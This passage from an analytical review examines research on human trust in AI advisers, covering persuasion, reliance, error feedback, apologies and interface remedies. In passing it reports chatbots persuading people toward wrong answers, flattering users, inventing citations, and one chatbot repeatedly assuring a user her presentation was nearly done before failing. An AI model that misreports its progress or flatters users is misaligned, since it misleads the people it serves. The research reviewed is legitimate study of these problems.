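Whether these beliefs lead to under-trust depends on the system. Researchers can check whether people were wise to follow a machine's count, because counting has a right answer. They often can't do the same for the meaning of an image, so people who prefer a human's reading of a painting aren't necessarily wrong.

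Knowledge of AI also seems to affect how much people trust it. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi's study of 3,600 Americans. Participants saw forecasts for the S&P 500 stock index from human analysts, an AI or a combination of the two. They generally preferred the human analysts, but those who knew more about AI responded more to its forecasts. The forecasts were equally impersonal for both groups, which suggests that the less knowledgeable participants were unsure whether the AI was any good. But people who are already keen on AI may also learn more about it.

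People sometimes prefer an adviser because it isn't human. MIT Sloan describes three experiments by So, Sussman and Yang in which the human and AI advisers had comparable competence. Most people preferred the human and were willing to pay more for one, but the preference reversed when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing. Someone with a humiliating debt may feel that a machine won't judge him. Giving the machine a face and a sympathetic voice could make it seem more like a person, and so more likely to judge him.

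Other people avoid AI for reasons unrelated to its answers. In King's College London's British survey, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of people said they deliberately limit their use, largely because of privacy and security. A person who won't type her medical history into a chatbot may still believe its advice would be right. A researcher would need to know what she thinks of the chatbot's accuracy before counting her as under-trusting it.

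### When people follow algorithms as readily as humans

Other experiments have found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore called it "algorithm appreciation" in a 2019 paper of that name. In one of their experiments, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate from an adviser and then guessed again. Everyone saw the same estimate, but the researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced it and others that it came from other people. To measure its influence, they used a standard formula:

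Weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average was 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. People can therefore give more weight to a bare number when they think a machine produced it, even without any human touches.

Logg and colleagues' results are fairly easy to reconcile with Dietvorst's, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. The human advisers in the weight experiment were not experts, whereas the medical studies compared AI with physicians. Many people might trust an algorithm more than a stranger but less than a doctor. In another experiment, professionals who regularly made national security forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Their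 confidence in their own judgement is a more likely reason for this than the algorithm's lack of social cues.

*Ненавидите нейросети?*, published by the Russian site SecurityLab in November 2026, describes three experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, with more than 1,250 participants in total. Musso and Kappes first asked people whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. The participants then made investments that could win or lose them real money. After each provisional decision, they received a recommendation from a human or an AI, assigned at random, and could change the amount they invested.

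People followed the AI's advice about as much as the human's. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were keener to have a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less. The same gap between attitude and behaviour appeared in the cross-cultural study of moral advice.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a conference poster, reports two earlier experiments by the same researchers. In the first, 138 people made 32 investments each, and in the second, 578 people made 26 each. Participants slightly preferred humans, averaging 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human), with 50 meaning indifference. The average weight of advice was 0.43, so someone who planned to invest £200 and was advised to invest £300 would typically have settled on £243.

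The news report omits an exception. People with a strong preference gave more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred, as Musso repeats in a 2024 summary of the two experiments. Strong opponents of AI may therefore be less open to its advice. For most people, though, a preference for human advisers poorly predicted how they used the advice they received.

People's choices between advisers exaggerate small differences in trust. Suppose a woman thinks a human adviser is right 72% of the time and an AI 70% of the time. She should pick the human every time she can choose, but if she receives advice from only one of them, she should give it almost the same weight whether it came from the human or the AI. Researchers who count her choices could conclude that she rejects AI, while researchers who measure how much weight she gives to advice would find hardly any difference between the two advisers.

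Equal influence doesn't show that people gave the advice the right weight. Suppose a user's error and the adviser's error are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low. The most accurate way of combining their two estimates is to give the advice this weight:

Best weight on advice = (user's typical error)² ÷ [(user's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

When the user and the adviser are equally accurate, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the user's, the best weight is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, and a weight of 0.43 would be far too low. Musso and Kappes did not test how good the investment advice was, and the best amount to invest also depends on how much risk a person wants to take. Their experiments are therefore evidence that people don't discount AI advice relative to human advice, but they don't show whether people under-trust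 both.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even larger gap between choices and behaviour. In three experiments with 1,176 people and real incentives, participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. Yet when people could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. If so, users may avoid a good tool that they would be happy with if they tried it. Seeing interim investment results weakened people's preference for the AI's advice, perhaps by distracting them from the quality of the recommendations.

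However, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" among those who must decide. The investment experiments therefore don't justify a general claim that people stop preferring humans when they have to act.

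### Chatbots that people know are chatbots

Recent experiments suggest that chatbots that openly present themselves as AI still have more than a little influence, so the label "AI" alone does not seem to be enough to make people ignore good advice.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. An AI chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund were significantly less effective. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice.

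Because one fund was better, the experiment shows how people responded to both good and bad AI advice. Many accepted the good advice, so they did not ignore the chatbot, but they were at least as easy to mislead. The share choosing the better fund fell more after bad advice than it rose after good advice, but this doesn't necessarily mean that bad advice was more persuasive. If most people would have chosen the better fund anyway, that share had less room to rise.

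Experts can be just as receptive. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect from data to analyse a policy with the help of an AI agent. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options and, unknown to the specialists, a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This wasn't over-trust in the sense of accepting wrong answers, since both options were defensible, but the result shows no clear sign of aversion to AI.

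The belief that machines are rigid can make them more persuasive. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies and tried to change each participant's mind, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people said an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in arguing with an AI.

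People who see machines as mechanical could therefore trust them less in one situation and be more influenced by them in another. They may doubt that a machine grasps nuance when they rate its advice, but also not bother to defend their own opinion against it.

People can also trust a chatbot more than a person without it influencing their decisions more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people discussed a real donation with an AI chatbot or another human, or decided without advice. They judged the AI to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The AI shared more facts and gave its reasons more often. Donations did not differ across the three groups. Since the human advisers had no effect on donations either, people may already have known how much they wanted to give.

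These experiments weaken the claim that people under-trust whatever they know to be AI, but they don't refute the narrower claim about plain interfaces, because most of the systems talked. Someone who thinks social cues create trust would expect talkative chatbots to be influential and would point to the red code as the real problem.

### Plain and conversational versions of the same answer

The closest support for the narrower claim comes from research on financial advice from romantic partners. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (2026) reports that people choosing between a safe bond fund and a risky fund of emerging-market shares were more likely to listen to their partner, or to a partner assisted by AI, than to an AI alone. The feeling that the adviser cared about their financial wellbeing explained their choices best, and confidence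 in the adviser's ability to analyse data mattered less. Adding simple human-like touches to the AI narrowed its disadvantage.

This suggests that missing signs of care can make people less willing to take a machine's advice. It doesn't show that they were wrong to hold back, because neither fund was right for everyone, and a partner often shares the household's money and knows how the other would feel about losing it. An experiment can detect under-trust only if the right answers are known.

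*Believing Anthropomorphism* met that condition, and people rated the correct answers as slightly less accurate without the synthetic voice. This is evidence that a plainer presentation can make people undervalue good information, but the effect is small. A voice that raises the odds of a higher rating by 12% would increase favourable ratings from 70 in 100 to about 72.

Users may also trust a plain version less overall only because they catch more of its mistakes. How users rate correct answers is therefore the best test of whether a plain interface causes under-trust.

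By that test, the evidence against the claim is at least as good as the evidence for it. In the Polish experiment on health claims, people rated true claims about equally in an article and in a chat, but were more sceptical of false claims in the article. Anderl and colleagues also found that people were better at judging texts when they read them as encyclopedia entries than when they heard them from Alexa. People's lower belief in the plain format seems to have come mostly from better judgement.

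Unlike a red code, however, an encyclopedia entry consists of complete, well-written sentences, and readers may associate it with knowledgeable human authors. Text without conversation can therefore still carry some of the cues that people use to judge one another. These experiments are good evidence that reliable information doesn't have to be conversational to be believed, but weaker evidence about alarms, scores and two-word warnings.

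Steyvers and colleagues tested nine-word replies, which are closer to what a terse machine would produce. People were less confident in these than in longer replies, but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Since people tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, the drop in confidence probably made their estimates more accurate. On questions where the model was nearly always right, the same drop could have led to under-trust.

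In the mostly classifier-based studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it 34% of the time. In a study where people thought the advice came from ChatGPT, they did so about 60% of the time. Participants in the ChatGPT study saw only its choice of country, with no conversation, so its conversational manner is unlikely to explain the difference. Its reputation may have contributed, and so may the questions, since people might give up a guess about Colombia's population more easily than a judgement about something they can see.

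Terse interfaces usually omit reasons as well as social cues. "Avoid combination" leaves out what would happen, how likely it is and whether it depends on the dose. People who give an unexplained warning less weight may be responding to the missing reasons rather than judging the machine as they would a person. A fair comparison would keep the facts the same. One group of patients could see a red box saying "Avoid combination. Together these drugs can damage the kidneys." Another could read, "I'm sorry your back hurts, but I'd avoid this combination, because together these drugs can damage the kidneys." A third could see only the red code.

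If patients heeded correct warnings more often in the sympathetic version than in the red box with reasons, missing social cues would be a cause of under-trust. If those two versions did equally well and the bare code did worse, designers could solve much of the problem by adding a sentence of explanation, without giving the checker a personality. The experiment would also need some false warnings, to test whether the extra words helped patients tell correct warnings from false ones or just made them more likely to obey both.

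## How trust changes after errors and with repeated use

Most of the experiments described so far measured trust within a single session, but many people use the same chatbot every day for months and have plenty of chances to find out how reliable it is. If they learned well from experience, the first impression made by fluent or friendly prose would soon stop mattering. How well they learn depends largely on how many of the chatbot's errors they notice.

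### Learning from the errors people notice

A beta distribution can describe a user's trust as a quantity that changes with experience. It is a curve showing how likely she thinks each possible level of accuracy is, from 0% to 100%. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape. They work like a running count of right and wrong answers, and their starting values stand for what she expected before she used the system:

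Expected accuracy = a ÷ (a + b)

Each answer that seems right adds 1 to a, and each answer that seems wrong adds 1 to b.

Suppose Nadia and Tom use a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Nadia has heard good things about it and starts with a = 9 and b = 1. Tom is doubtful and starts with a = 5 and b = 5. Both see the same ten answers, two of which are wrong. Tom notices both errors, but Nadia notices only one.

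| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy at the start | 90% | 50% |
| Answers that seem right | 9 | 8 |
| Answers that seem wrong | 1 | 2 |
| New values of a and b | 18 and 2 | 13 and 7 |
| Expected accuracy after 10 answers | 90% | 65% |
| Expected accuracy after 100 answers at the same rates | 90% | 77% |

After ten answers, Nadia over-trusts the chatbot by 10 percentage points and Tom under-trusts it by 15. Further use helps only Tom, whose early doubts matter less as he sees more answers. Nadia's count keeps confirming what she already believed, so she becomes surer of it. The standard deviation of her curve, which measures her uncertainty, shrinks from 9 percentage points to 3 over 100 answers.

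In the long run, the accuracy a user perceives depends on the errors she catches:

Apparent accuracy = 1 − (share of errors noticed × error rate)

If a user noticed only a quarter of the errors made by a chatbot that was right 80% of the time, it would eventually seem right 95% of the time. A plain tool that was right 94% of the time and displayed an error message whenever it failed would seem slightly worse, although it made less than a third as many mistakes. The user could therefore prefer the less reliable system without applying any rule learned from dealing with people.

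Errors in chat are easy to miss because people often ask about things they don't know. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, add that the results of dietary or career advice may take years to appear and may also be affected by many other things. People may never settle who was right in a quarrel or a historical dispute.

Users also seldom test a chatbot's reliability within the conversation. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 American undergraduates over an academic year. Only seven students showed signs of testing ChatGPT, for example by asking "are you sure". In one chat, ChatGPT recommended a novel that didn't exist, with a full synopsis and a publication date. The student asked where to find it, got a vague reply, asked one unrelated question and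 left. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as a quiet loss of trust, but the student may have gone to look for the book. The logs also don't include any checking students did elsewhere.

### When people find out which answers were wrong

Jones and colleagues tested how much feedback matters. In their largest experiment, 420 students answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability and similar subjects, each with two possible answers, and then got advice on five of them. Some discussed each puzzle with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. Others saw only a one-line hint stating an answer. The advice on the first four of these puzzles was either all right or all wrong, and half the students were told the correct answer after each one.

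The fifth puzzle was the one each student had been surest of and had got right. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
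| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students got feedback, they relied much less on a chatbot that had been wrong. When they got none, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Students also learned from the record of a one-line hint, so this kind of learning doesn't require conversation. But conversation made wrong advice more persuasive in every case, even after students had seen the adviser fail four times.

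Feedback also had a drawback. Two thirds of the students who knew that the chatbot had been right four times let it talk them out of a correct answer. Their trust was reasonable given its record. Feedback helped them judge how far to trust the chatbot in general, but a good record is little help in telling which of its answers are wrong.

In an earlier experiment, students received no feedback, and the last puzzle was one they were unsure about. They adopted the chatbot's answer 89% of the time if it had been wrong four times before and 90% if it had been right. Students who had used the chatbot that had been wrong did rate it as making more errors (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They seem to have sensed a problem but not acted on it.

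Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than building up from a low level. In their last experiment, which gave everyone feedback, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. When the adviser disagreed with them about the first puzzle, people adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's 50% of the time. After GPT-5 had given four correct answers, people adopted its answer 90% of the time, a rise that could be due to chance. If it had been right only half the time, they adopted its answer 55% of the time. However, a comparison that better accounted for whether the adviser was arguing for a true answer found a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record may add some trust.

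A good record barely helped the human advisers. Participants adopted a human adviser's final answer 51% of the time if the adviser had always been right and 45% if the adviser had been right half the time. Participants weren't told whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI. If people judged machines as they judge people, a good record should have helped both kinds of adviser about equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to be more consistent, or that the human advisers explained correct answers so badly that they got little credit for them.

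These chatbots were instructed to persuade, and some were wrong every time, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. But they show that people can learn little about an adviser's reliability from conversation alone, even when the adviser is always wrong.

### Whether people forgive human-like systems

People tend to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Human-like features might slow that loss. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers was more resistant to breakdown, especially when people were more uncertain. Human-like attempts to repair trust largely removed the differences between the advisers.

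The advice really was getting worse, so losing trust more slowly meant over-trusting it more. The same patience would be an advantage if a system that was usually right made one unlucky error, because giving up on it would be a mistake.

Later work casts doubt on the effect. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice went from always right to always wrong. Trust declined differently for different advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. However, each participant dealt with all four advisers, which may have encouraged comparisons, and a study of 60 people could miss a small effect.

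In *More human-likeness, more trust?*, Kulms and Kopp (2019) found that human-like advisers got higher trust ratings, but people's decisions to take advice depended only on its quality. A human-like manner may therefore do more to preserve people's stated trust in a system than their willingness to follow its advice.

### Apologies

Chatbots often apologise when users point out errors. A colleague's apology is some evidence that she will take more care, because she has admitted a fault and may be embarrassed if she repeats it. A chatbot doesn't risk embarrassment, and correcting it in one chat doesn't make its model more accurate in general.

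In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with scripted lines such as "That's completely false" and collected 32,340 replies. The models apologised in 33% of the replies, but in 59% of those apologies they kept the original claim unchanged. Only 1.5% of all replies replaced the claim with a different one.

Keeping a claim is often correct, because the scripts challenged both right and wrong answers. The opposite failure is to apologise and abandon a right answer. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", which made them less accurate on average. In the new tests, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Users therefore can't safely take an apology or a changed answer as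 a sign that the chatbot has corrected itself.

People care how a chatbot apologises. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a sexist career suggestion, invented a citation or gave the wrong time for a reservation. Participants chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the error and an expression of sympathy. They generally preferred explanations, but favoured sympathy after the sexist suggestion and had no clear preference after the invented citation.

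People's preference for an apology does not show that they trusted the chatbot again. Every version in Ashktorab and colleagues' study included an apology, and the study did not test whether people followed later advice. The chatbot also always fixed its mistake, because the researchers had written the correction. One explanation said that the chatbot had invented the citation because it writes from patterns in its training data without checking them. Users who took this seriously would have had reason to trust the chatbot less, and should have doubted the replacement citation too, since it came from the same chatbot.

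Research on restoring trust in robots gives mixed results. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises restore less trust as failures accumulate, and trust drops especially sharply when a robot breaks a promise. People evidently notice a lack of improvement when the failures are obvious. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which the most effective explanation blamed something outside the robot. Ashktorab and colleagues cite another experiment, in which human-like agents regained more trust by accepting blame and machine-like agents by blaming circumstances. None of these results links the recovery of trust to improvement in the system. Trust recovered more when the explanation suited the kind of agent giving it, and a system could give such an explanation whether or not it was true.

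### Weeks and months of use

The novelty of a chatbot may wear off. Fabes and colleagues list novelty as one phase of a user's relationship with a chatbot, alongside calibration, stability and rupture, but they don't measure how long it lasts. The studies that followed users over time had conflicting results. In the three-week study that Heyselaar cites, people liked a chatbot less with each conversation. In one that Fabes and colleagues cite, users of the companion app Replika came to trust it more deeply and disclose more. But Replika's users had chosen the app and could leave if they got bored, so the study may mostly have followed people the app suited.

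Repeated help can also affect a user's own skills. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month in 2025. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news photos with headlines were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The discussions raised their accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes.

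Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation, but their data suggest a less alarming interpretation. When participants judged items at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.127). A lasting loss of skill should have clearly lowered these scores too. Participants may instead have been tired by the end of a session, or slow to resume thinking for themselves after several minutes of help. The study can't separate these explanations because no comparison group did the task without AI.

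The evidence that people failed to improve is stronger. But 18 of the 67 began as sceptics and ended the month with more confidence in the AI's help, and some of them said it had taught them to recognise false information. Trusting this chatbot's verdicts was sensible, because the researchers had removed the six items it got wrong. Trusting a less reliable one would be dangerous, because if relying on it makes users worse at spotting false claims, they will also notice fewer of its errors, and it will seem more accurate than before.

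*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that participants' confidence in their AI-assisted solutions to one complex problem rose from 63.6% to 93.8% over three rounds, without a matching improvement in their ability to solve problems independently. This suggests growing over-trust, but the result concerns a single problem, and higher confidence would be justified if the AI had also become better at solving it.

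It remains unclear whether heavy users are better or worse calibrated. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 students, found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more. They may over-trust it, they may have learned that it works well for what they ask, or they may use it more because they trusted it from the start. A survey of trust alone can't show which explanation is right. People's accounts of their own checking can also be misleading. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified everything but accepted the model's summaries uncritically.

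### Why users differ

Nadia and Tom ended up with different levels of trust because they had different expectations and noticed different errors. Real users differ in both ways. Fabes and colleagues describe a four-week randomised experiment in which people who trusted a chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent on it.

Knowledge helps people notice errors if they are confident in what they know. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimate that a chatbot arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were right but 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also somewhat harder to persuade. A general feeling of expertise may not be enough, because in a study by Steyvers and colleagues it did not detectably help participants judge a model's answers.

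Lonelier people tend to trust chatbots more, see them as more human and feel more connected to them, according to research cited by Fabes and colleagues. These findings are correlational, so they can't show that loneliness causes the trust. Trust didn't simply rise or fall with age in Cohn and colleagues' sample, where the youngest and oldest adults were both warier of a system's answers than average.

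The stakes should affect how carefully people check, but habit may matter more, as it did in *The Decision to Verify*.

### Weighing the gains against the errors

Some people keep using a chatbot after it has failed them badly. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* describes Rhonda, an American business owner who asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly assured her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including leaving a religious cult.

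Rhonda was one of 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore whom the researchers interviewed in 2025. The researchers argue that such people weigh how much more capable a chatbot makes them feel against the harm an error might do, rather than first deciding whether to trust it and then using it on that basis. Their judgement is mainly about themselves and what they can now do, rather than about the machine. One medical student, whose chatbot had invented a figure while advising him on investments, said that his trust couldn't be broken because he had never trusted it.

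A simple formula expresses the trade-off:

Expected benefit = P(right) × gain − P(wrong) × cost

Continued use of a chatbot after an error does not prove over-trust. Suppose a right answer saves a user one hour and a wrong one wastes two. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, she gains 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 hours per answer on average, so using it is worthwhile even if she considers it unreliable.

But the user still needs to know how often the chatbot is right. Suppose a wrong answer wastes four hours instead of two. She then loses half an hour per answer on average. If she notices only half the errors, she will think the chatbot is right 85% of the time and expect to gain a quarter of an hour per answer. The medical student had the same problem. He said he didn't trust the chatbot, but his general distrust didn't help him spot the invented figure, which he found only after a long conversation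 based on it.

The agency account therefore explains why people keep using chatbots better than it explains why they believe particular answers. It is also compatible with trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, since a person who accepts the risk of an error because she expects to benefit overall is making herself vulnerable. Lee and See had already argued that trust is only one influence on reliance. The interviews add evidence that feeling more capable can be another powerful influence, though the researchers acknowledge that some of these gains in capability may be illusory.

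The study can't show how common this reasoning is, because the researchers, several of whom work at Google, recruited only daily chatbot users, which excluded anyone who had stopped using one after a bad error. The participants who felt they gained most tended to have unpredictable lives and little support. Angela, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, consulted a chatbot about her diet, grief and relationships, and called it her "big sister". Participants who doubted their own judgement were also more likely to defer to the chatbot and to blame themselves when it failed. A user who mistakes a chatbot's error for her own won't trust the chatbot any less.

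## What brings trust back into line with reliability

A user who mistakes a chatbot's error for her own needs a way to tell that the chatbot made it. Developers can change what the model writes, designers what surrounds an answer on the screen, and teachers or regulators what users know before they read it. As with the three invented interfaces, a remedy that makes people accept fewer wrong answers improves discrimination only if they still accept the right ones.

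### What the model writes

Steyvers and colleagues found that hedges help when they match a model's confidence, so developers need a model that hedges honestly. One way to get it is to have the model state the probability that each answer is right during training, and to penalise it with the Brier score. If the real chance is p and the model states q, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

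The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 100% brings an average penalty of 0.40, while a stated confidence of 60% brings 0.24. A rater who picks the more convincing of two replies doesn't apply this penalty.

Developers can also remove words that suggest a mind. Macrine proposes replacing "I think" with "The model outputs", and "I understand" with "The pattern matches". Belosevic and Buschmeier (2024) tested words like "understand" in *Linguistic-Based Reflection on Trust Calibration in Conversations with LLM-Based Chatbots*. In their study, 32 students read a virtual tutor's replies to maths problems and rated from 1 to 4 whether the tutor could help. A tutor that answered directly scored 1.93. One that said something like "all right" and asked a clarifying question scored 2.98, and one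 that used words like "understand" with its question scored 3.23.

Most of that rise came with the acknowledgement and the question, and a tutor that asks what a student means may well be more helpful. The human-like verbs added only a quarter of a point. Belosevic and Buschmeier suggest adding a second agent that flags such phrases and offers to help the student judge the reply, but haven't tested it. Their ratings also can't show whether plainer wording would help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

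Less flattery should also lower trust that a chatbot hasn't earned, although Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering replies.

### Sources and explanations

The best evidence that an interface can help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In its main experiment, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some replies gave only the answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

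| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

People who saw only the answers found the wrong ones more plausible, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Overall agreement hardly changed (72.7% without sources, 70.8% with them), so people judged the answers better without becoming more cautious. Explanations, by contrast, mainly made people agree more.

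Even with this improvement, people who were given sources were right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Only about 28% of them opened a link. When Theta was wrong, links also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, which suggests that some took the mere presence of links as a good sign. These links were real and mostly accurate. A chatbot that attached irrelevant links might raise confidence just as much without giving users a way to catch its mistakes.

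Explanations did help when they revealed the mistake. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil began with "yes" but then said that 213 million of the continent's 430 million people live there, which is slightly less than half. People were right more often when a wrong explanation contradicted itself like this than when it was consistent. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and a system that writes better would do so less often.

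Asking a chatbot to justify itself seems to do little. In a smaller study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

Other experiments also found that extra reasoning can lead people to accept more of an AI's advice without judging it any better. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasoning made people more likely to follow an AI's mistakes in decisions about tutoring, while highlighting parts of the text had no detectable effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, switching from one way of presenting advice to a richer one raised the share of right advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but it raised the share of wrong advice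 they followed almost as much, from 56.2% to 64.6%.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A reader can look up Brazil's population in a few seconds, but she often can't check a plausible paragraph without doing the work herself.

### Friction before accepting

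Designers can make people think before they accept an AI's answer, a technique researchers call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three kinds on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested both and was right about the ingredient three quarters of the time. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

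When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time without forcing and 48% with it. Yet across all the questions, they found the right ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time without forcing and 57% with it. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, their accuracy was about 72% without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing apparently made people more cautious and slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but because the AI was usually right, small losses on its many good suggestions cancelled most of the gain on its few bad ones. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, people scored 35% without forcing and 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, people who had no AI still found the right ingredient much more often than either group, 49% of the time.

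*To Trust or to Think* also warns that forcing may mostly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their acceptance of wrong ingredients fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. But the two drops, 20 and 13 points, are fairly similar, and each half of the sample was small, so the unequal benefit is a reasonable worry but not a firm result.

Later work is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some containing planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second had to say how the result would change if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance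 most effectively. It reduced over-reliance compared with the what-if exercise, but did not detectably do so compared with no exercise. After they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45). *AI Watchdog* reports a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which none of three kinds of cognitive forcing reduced the AI's influence.

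The most extreme kind of friction is to give no advice. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026), in *Trust by Design*, built a chatbot that asks students open questions, one at a time, about what they have written, and never recommends or interprets anything. They argue that this "Socratic" dialogue keeps trust in line with what the system can do. In their pilot, the three participants who used the dialogue rated their experience at 1.50 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the one who didn't use it rated theirs at 0.

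That is not evidence about reliance, which Hassan and colleagues did not measure. Some of the interviews even suggest the opposite. One student said it was like "talking with someone real", so refusing to give advice had not removed the social response. Another said the bot tells you that you think correctly whether you do or not. Hassan and colleagues count this remark as evidence of honest, unflattering replies, but it sounds more like a complaint about flattery, or a loose translation. The approach may suit a student reflecting on a quarrel with a classmate, but it would be useless to the man who wants to know whether he can take ibuprofen.

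### Warnings

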